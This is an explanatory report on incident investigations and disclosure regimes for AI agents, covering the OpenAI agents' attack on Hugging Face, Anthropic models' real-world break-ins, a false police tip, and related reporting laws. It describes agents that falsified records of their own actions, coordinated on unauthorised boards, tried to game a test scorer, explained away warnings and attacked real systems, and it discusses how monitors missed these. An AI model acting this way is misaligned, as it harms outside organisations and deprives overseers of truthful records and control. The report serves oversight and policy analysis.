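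The model made serious mistakes. While preparing an early chart, it overlooked a large amount of data, and it reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine work. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

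Some of their results are therefore more reliable than others. A simple text search identified the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board, and anyone with the data could repeat it. The estimate that about 700 of them joined the attack depends on how the model interpreted each transcript. The model's judgements about motives are even less reliable. A model from another company could have repeated part of the analysis as a check, but OpenAI would have had to allow it to use confidential records.

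### When the system alters its own records

Agents had falsified the recorded results of some of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the total. OpenAI could therefore have handed over every file in good faith and still given the investigators false information. In the Surgisphere and ivermectin cases, by contrast, critics doubted the people who supplied the data.

Every falsification the investigators found was a small and obvious test. That is only partly reassuring, because successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. The investigators argued that if agents had moved on to hiding important actions, some intermediate attempts would probably have been visible. Their argument is reasonable, but they used GPT-5.6 Sol for the search, and it missed at least one falsification they knew about.

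One safeguard is to compare the agents' transcripts with records kept elsewhere. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts also show the agents losing access then. The investigators could compare the transcripts with the messages on the board too. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had enough control of the system that held it to change messages fairly easily. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but they had no transcripts from those last days. They thought agents were unlikely to have changed the copy in any important way.

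A copy made before the agents gained that control would have been better evidence. To have such a copy in future tests, a company would have to send logs continuously to storage that the agents cannot reach, because it may not learn of an incident until the agents have had time to change the originals.

### Corrections to motive and scale

In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that all the evidence suggested the agents had entered Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. The investigators found that, before the attack began, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, which took them four hours according to Greenblatt (2026). The agents' reasoning showed that they expected the scorer, the program that marks the test, to reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of them searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's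 version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the intrusion could not have improved the agents' scores.

The evidence for this correction comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol tagged every reason each agent gave, then marked one as the main reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents that mentioned it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
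| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 | About 60% |
| To find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 | About 30% |

The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and warned that the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's original explanation therefore had some basis but was incomplete. In its summary of 26 August, OpenAI still called looking up solutions a primary driver of the incident, although it noted that many agents had continued after finding the right answer. The difference between the motives matters for prevention because removing the solutions from Hugging Face would have done little to deter an agent trying to deceive the scorer.

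The inquiry also showed how large the incident was. OpenAI had named the models in its July statement but had not said how many agents were involved. Researchers had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

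OpenAI made the other large correction. Its staff disclosed at the conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and had continued to attack the company's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not confirm either claim because both concerned events outside the agreed dates.

### Were the terms too narrow?

Critics objected to those limits. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compares the inquiry to a plane crash investigation in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators have only days to read the logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal argues that groups such as METR risk losing access if they press a company too hard. He wants dozens of people with no relationship to the company to have as much time and access as they need. Representative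 Greg Casar also complained to OpenAI about the limited scope.

Wildeford's comparison partly fits. OpenAI told the investigators that rebuilding the internal system on 6 July had erased the messages on an earlier board, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. But OpenAI's technical report says staff preserved the old system's storage, so some of those messages may survive.

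Wijk and colleagues were more favourable, calling the exercise "an excellent precedent". Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to them in some depth, and the company provided far more data than it had first planned, including reasoning that AI companies seldom show outsiders. It also gave them much more computing capacity for the analysis when they asked. They acknowledge that they hope to be invited back, but the growth from 80 transcripts to 1,300 supports their praise.

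Both sides are partly right. The inquiry produced good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, and its account of that week is the best available. It produced almost no evidence on whether OpenAI should have stopped them in May or June, so it cannot settle that question, on which the public has only the company's own report.

### The posts on a German wiki

On 4 September, four researchers released collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which did not depend on OpenAI's permission. It describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, mostly on an almost abandoned German website that anyone could edit. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the site to share answers to timed research tasks. Their activity began in May and mostly ended on 22 June, a day after the first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that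 the company had discovered the activity and intervened.

OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and did not say when it learned of the posts. It considered them similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report but would not say when. The date could affect whether the company had met its legal duties.

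Five days after the discovery, a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) referred to "nearly 20,000 posts". Its footnote cites the four researchers' website, so the number is their count of 18,000 rounded up, not a second count. The letter also treats the posts as part of the same rogue operation as the Hugging Face attack, but the researchers believed a different group of agents had written them.

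The OECD's automated monitor added to the confusion with at least three entries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the posts with the Hugging Face attack. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the posts to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) puts their start in May 2023, but they were made in 2026. Someone who counted incidents by the dates in these entries could wrongly conclude that rogue agents were also active on the site in 2023 and 2024.

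The wiki researchers could read the agents' posts but not the records of their reasoning, which OpenAI held. The METR and Redwood investigators had read such records, but only for the events OpenAI had agreed to show them. Neither 26 August report explicitly mentioned the wiki, but Wijk and colleagues noted that several OpenAI researchers had told them that these models generally tend to improvise message boards.

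The wiki researchers published nearly all the posts, with personal information removed, and asked others to analyse them. Within days, volunteers were finding more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By contrast, an outsider who doubts a claim about the Hugging Face attack cannot repeat the investigators' analysis without OpenAI's consent.

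In his letter, Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list every similar incident and every website its agents had used, and to explain whether it had withheld information from the investigators. He set a deadline of 24 September.

### Finding out why the agents did it

Even complete transcripts would not explain how the models came to behave this way. Just before the inquiry began, METR proposed that AI companies systematically record such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

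Under the proposal, investigators would first establish what happened, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training. To do this, they would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also have the model retrained without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could supply basic facts sooner.

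The Hugging Face inquiry was closer to the narrower kind. Its investigators interviewed staff and read transcripts, but they did not examine the training data or run the main model, which even OpenAI's own researchers were barred from accessing.

OpenAI's partial explanation is that it trains some models to work in groups, which it believes led agents to communicate even where they had no permission. Staff reviewed one training run that had contributed to the main model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common as training continued. That fits the explanation, but other parts of the training could have had the same effect. Retraining a similar model without the group tasks would be a better test. According to its technical report, OpenAI kept the main model's files in restricted storage, so investigators could still compare it with the retrained model if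 the company gave them access.

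## Failure reports written by AI companies

Outsiders rarely get even the limited access that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood, so the public learns of most failures inside AI companies from post-incident reports. A company uses these reports to explain what went wrong, why, and what it has changed. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about faults that their users had complained about. By 2026, Anthropic was reporting break-ins that the victims had not noticed.

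### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had convinced staff that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

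OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" on his blog. He was much happier with the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May.

The second account describes how the training went wrong. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

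Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests. The results were generally good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small group of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. OpenAI's first explanation had left out the lack of a sycophancy test, the testers' doubts and the decision to release the update despite them.

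The user trial was a poor check because it partly measured what the training had rewarded. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings by flattering users would have scored well in both training and the trial. Neither account gives a measurement of how much more sycophantic the model had become, so readers could not judge how serious the fault was or whether the older version was much better.

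### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's users began complaining about the quality of Claude's answers in August 2025, and the company expanded its explanation in stages. On 9 September, it reported two bugs in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), said both were already fixed, and thanked users whose detailed reports had helped to find them. The first bug had lasted from 5 August to 4 September. Three days later, Anthropic added that the second bug had also affected an older model, Opus 3. Its full account of 17 September, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), described three bugs.

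All three bugs were in the infrastructure that delivers Claude's answers, which runs on three hardware platforms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one request misdirected.

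A small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If each request has a 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sends 100 has about a 55% chance of being affected at least once (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). The real errors were concentrated among fewer users than this calculation implies, because the system tended to send a person's later requests to the same server. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and the company's averages barely changed.

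Anthropic's benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults appeared. The three bugs overlapped and had different symptoms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

Anthropic said that it never reduces quality to cope with demand. Willison quoted this statement, which outsiders had no way to verify. Openness became an issue again in April 2026, after new faults in Claude Code. Fortune reported that Anthropic told critics it had documented the causes "in full".

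### Searching old test records

Users can complain about a bad answer, but they cannot see what a model does during a company's internal tests. Anthropic started looking for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. On 23 July, staff began reviewing 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. They stopped all such tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day.

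The company told the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In each case, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, run by a partner company called Irregular, was connected by mistake. Three models had entered real organisations' systems:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company in four separate runs and reached several hundred rows of its data.
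- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software, which ran on 15 outside systems, and then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems.
- **An internal research model** broke into a company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic had missed the incidents too, because it generally checked only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests, as it acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

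In its July search, Anthropic used an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Staff discovered this in August while gathering records for METR's upcoming independent investigation. The missed transcripts showed a fourth break-in, in January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Preparing for an outside investigation had therefore improved the evidence before METR's investigators began.

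Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding those four is only a weak test of the method, because a search that caught 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic also relied on its own model to recognise misbehaviour by its own models.

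A longer search cannot answer every question about the delay. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar repeated two questions that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed: whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. If someone did see a warning, the incidents would look more like OpenAI's, where staff saw several warnings and did not act on them.

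Anthropic had urged other companies to review their records. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

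### Withdrawing an explanation

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this. By 31 August it blamed both kinds of failure. On 9 September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

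It had changed its mind after experiments. Researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and edited the evidence to see whether the models acted differently. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the outputs from the incident, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during the attack.

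Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. If the models had attacked because of an honest mistake about their surroundings, clearer instructions and a properly sealed test would have solved most of the problem. But a model that explains away warnings could also cause harm in other settings, though Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use.

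The experiments also undermined Anthropic's cautious suggestion in the July report that more advanced models might behave better. Anthropic had noted that its newest model, the internal one, was the only one of the three to stop on its own. But when researchers restarted that model from points in its transcript, it usually continued the attack. It may have stopped by chance, which nobody could have known from a single run.

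In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so Anthropic was unsure how far the result applies to real situations. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets outsiders examine part of the evidence. In July it had withheld the other transcripts to protect the victims.

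The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was the first to report another case. On 4 August, it published a report on its hacking test of Mythos 5. The model had gone beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 80 days later, together with an independent report.

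The institute's figure has a clear denominator and gives a rate of 21%. Anthropic's search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's total covers several models and every run in which Claude could have had access. The difference in rates therefore does not mean that the institute's test was 5,000 times more dangerous.

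### Three dates for a false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covered less serious behaviour, such as submitting real forms and getting around restrictions on data. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, but some identified themselves. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that, according to the US State Department, an Anthropic model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model should have been filling in a practice copy of the form.

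Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police department a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached the department's site, where it wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

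ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the company told the police on 7 October. The police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident", but the delays in detection and reporting had different causes. Most of the delay was in detection, which took 72 days and which better monitoring could have shortened. Notification took another nine days and depended on decisions inside the company.

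In another case, most of the known delay came after detection. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It waited a month to tell the government, then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

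The police can check when a tip arrived on their website and when Anthropic contacted them, but only Anthropic has the records that show when its staff first saw the problem. A company that wanted to appear prompt could report a late detection date, such as the day its lawyers confirmed the facts, and an outsider would need its internal messages to disprove it. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this.

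Publication is a fourth date, which the company does not always control. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) shows that Philadelphia's police announced the false tip while Anthropic was still preparing to publish.

Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. The police website flagged the tip as spam, so no detective saw it, although officials did not explain why. Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent the harm, so the tip probably counts as a near harm under the AI Incident Database's definition. Government officials used much stronger language, calling the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. They demanded that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately, and federal guidance followed a week later. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal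 Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic, meanwhile, cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Comparing the reports

| Report | Time to detection | Time from detection to disclosure | Evidence released | Outside check | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-4o, 2025 | 2 days after full release | Days; full account after 5 days | Description of training and tests, no measurements | None described | Second account added the testers' doubts and the missing test |
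| Anthropic on Claude's faults, 2025 | About a month for the first bug | About a week; full account on 17 September | Error rates and technical detail | None described | Third bug and another model added |
| Anthropic on four break-ins, 2026 | Up to about 3 months for the first three, 7 for the fourth | 6 days for the first three, up to 6 weeks for the fourth | One transcript and the results of experiments | METR agreed to investigate | Fourth case added, explanation changed |
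| Anthropic on the British test, 2026 | – | 80 days after the tester's own report | Analysis of the nine runs | The tester and an independent report | – |
| Anthropic on forms and restrictions, 2026 | 72 days for the police tip | 11 days for the tip | Short descriptions, organisations unnamed | Police and State Department confirmed basic facts | – |

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than its agreement with OpenAI. It lets investigators see transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information with them. The work was to last eight weeks, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed.

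### Selective reports and private logs

Critics have good reason to suspect that companies' own reports are selective. Fischer and Presta point out that companies now decide how, when and what to report. In the first three rows of the table, the later account was also less favourable to the company than the first. Longer investigations tend to uncover more problems, so this pattern does not prove bias. The July explanation is harder to excuse, because Anthropic favoured the milder interpretation even though it already had a transcript in which Mythos 5 recognised that publishing its software on the real internet would be a real attack.

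Anthropic defended its incomplete analysis by saying it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That explains the gaps, but the company could have published the same facts in July without deciding on the cause. Victims needed to know at once that someone had entered their systems, and they could have waited six weeks to learn why the model had done it.

But the companies alone hold most of the evidence. No outsider could have found the January break-in, since even Anthropic had missed it for months. Publishing also exposes companies to the lawsuits McGregor says they fear, and Hoefer notes that regulators and prosecutors can use a candid report too. ABC News reports that an AI safety group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

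Openness can also make a company look worse than its competitors. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took 24 of its cases from public company documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Those numbers mostly reflect how much each company published. A customer or regulator who ranked companies' safety by them would penalise Anthropic for its openness and reward any company that had published nothing. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also warns that companies may have had much more serious incidents that they did not report or catch.

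Damaging admissions in a company's report are usually credible, because a company has little reason to invent a break-in or to claim falsely that it ignored its testers. Statements that nothing worse happened, that the harm was minimal or that the cause was a simple mistake deserve less trust until someone outside the company has seen the logs.

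## Laws and official channels for reporting AI incidents

Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November 2026 that no US federal law clearly requires a company to tell anyone that its AI has broken out of a test. The European Union and several American states have reporting laws, but these mostly require reports only when there is serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore largely decided for themselves what to disclose about their models' break-ins, and when.

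### The European duties

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They must track "serious incidents" and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary 2025 code of practice gives companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

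The second duty applies to companies that supply high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, education and medical devices. They must report incidents to a national authority. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a company has two days to report if its system seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days if someone dies, and 15 days in other cases. It must also investigate what happened. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that a recent amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

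The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, so near misses do not count.

### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

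- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt.

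Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. An earlier version covered only incidents above a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version uses California's definition. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with the same deadline and start date.

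| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Required investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office | No independent one |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Suppliers of the systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority | By the company |
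| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in urgent cases | No independent one |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of the most advanced models | As in California | 72 hours | State authorities | No independent one |

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

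Californian officials said that the attack did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published on 18 September 2026 by the AI governance think tank GovAI. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the first and third categories, and the damage was far from catastrophic.

The fourth category comes closer to covering the attack. OpenAI's agents set up unauthorised message boards and falsified some records of their actions. The exemption for provoked deception might not have applied, because the company had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the deception also demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law gives no measure of that increase, and the company judges it first.

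OpenAI notified the EU authorities, though it may not have been obliged to. Fischer and Presta point out that the attack arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. A company that disagreed could have chosen not to report the attack and argued the point later.

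Fischer and Presta call the AI Office's response an investigation, but the formal probes that Stanciuc reported as looming had not begun by 6 December. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission's powers to inspect models and fine their developers began only on the 2nd of that month. Hugging Face had shut the agents out 20 days before that date.

A stricter deadline would have made little difference to OpenAI's first announcement. Its staff found the stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, and the company admitted responsibility the next day, well within New York's 72-hour deadline. Outsiders lacked information about the warnings OpenAI had received since May, and none of these laws clearly required the company to report those warnings.

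### Federal guidance on control incidents

Three US agencies published a broader definition on 16 October 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) handles intelligence and secures government systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian networks. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the government's preferred term for advanced AI.

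An SI control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator has set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they do not regard the agent as the main cause.

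This is a considerable change from May, when *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides by NIST staff, proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from misuse or malfunction. If an agent escaped from a test and hurt nobody, the escape would have fitted neither category, but it is an incident under the October definition.

The definition appears to cover OpenAI's earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent with forbidden internet access, and on 27 June staff traced a security alert to the hacking test. If a law had required OpenAI to report control incidents within seven days of discovery, its reports would have been due in early June and on 4 July, before the company resumed testing on 7 July and those tests led to the attack. However, staff might not have filed the reports, because they did not recognise how serious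 the signals were, and the government might not have acted on them.

Anthropic's break-ins are harder to classify. Claude had instructions to attack a target, but those instructions described a simulation, and a mistake had connected the test to the internet. An operator could argue that Claude was following instructions. But the agencies' examples include an agent that exploits a misconfiguration caused by human error, which suggests the agencies would probably count at least some of these cases.

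The agencies list a severity scale as future work. Until they produce one, an agent that reads one forbidden file and an agent that attacks another company could both count as control incidents, depending on what each company considers "significant".

Several of the practices concern evidence. According to Hoefer, companies should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause and write a report afterwards. They should then strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Tamper-resistant logs would have helped the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who found falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts. The last three practices are to coordinate with the organisations affected, notify the government and share information publicly. Companies can report incidents and near misses to all three agencies, but none of this is compulsory.

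The agencies also warn companies against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. This is already common practice, as Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports his explanation that there is too much data for people to read. A company that does this could miss incidents, as Anthropic missed its January break-in, and so have nothing to report.

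In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. It names evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among the areas that need further work.

### The White House, Congress and China

The White House has demanded more than the guidance recommends. The demand for immediate disclosure after Anthropic's visa applications came from the administration's new Super Intelligence Force. A few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. This was the situation on 3 November, when Hoefer described it. At the end of the month, Fischer and Presta still found no clear legal duty to comply with the demand.

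Members of Congress have proposed several ways to create an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, his office argues that the US has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers and set the thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. Developers would have seven days after discovering dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to report them, and the department would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

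A seven-day reporting deadline shortens only the delay after discovery. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, so the deadline would have shortened that delay by about three weeks. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false police tip and nine more to tell the police, so the deadline would have shortened the 81-day total by only two days.

H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would create a voluntary system for reporting AI flaws. Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced it on 18 June, and the House referred it to its science committee. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, NIST would consult CISA and set up a programme to collect reports of AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws, with common definitions and a national database.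 Engineers could use the database to fix some flaws before they cause incidents, but the bill would not require anyone to explain an incident that had already happened.

A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, combines incident reporting with independent audits and model assessments, with requirements that depend on the size of the developer. Representatives Obernolte and Franklin introduced it on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the eleven bills in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act has since been revised but was still not law on 4 December (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

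The US also announced a channel with China for AI incidents after a summit in September, Axios reported. Either government could use such a channel to explain that a runaway agent was not a deliberate attack. But a government can share only what it knows, and American companies have no clear federal duty to tell the US government about AI incidents.

### NASA's confidential reports

People who propose better AI reporting often point to aviation, which has separate systems for near misses and accidents. The system for near misses grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but there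 was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, began collecting pilots' reports of their own mistakes in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has no such power, so it took over the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 and still runs it.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. NASA's analysts read them, sometimes phone the person for details, and then remove identifying information. They send out alerts about urgent hazards and put the anonymous reports in a public database. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA warns against using the number of reports to measure how often something happens.

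Reporters also get legal protection, called a safe harbour. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it. If it learns of the violation another way, it can still record it, but it normally waives the penalty if the person reported within ten days and had not acted deliberately. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. These limits prevent pilots from escaping punishment for reckless flying by reporting it.

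### Accident investigators with legal powers

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. Airlines must notify it immediately and preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and relevant documents. Its investigators can inspect aircraft and records and subpoena evidence. The airline and the manufacturer usually provide technical experts, because they know the aircraft best, but their lawyers and insurers cannot take part. The board alone decides on the probable cause and publishes it.

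The NTSB cannot fine anyone or change a rule. It makes recommendations, which the FAA must answer but may reject. US law also prevents people who sue for damages from using the board's accident report as evidence, although they can use the underlying facts. This gives companies less reason to dispute the report's wording.

NASA depends on pilots to volunteer information that nobody else has, and they would stop if their reports led to an inquiry that named them. The NTSB has to know who did what, and it cannot count on airlines to volunteer this because they may have a lot to lose. NASA therefore does not keep accident reports confidential and passes them on.

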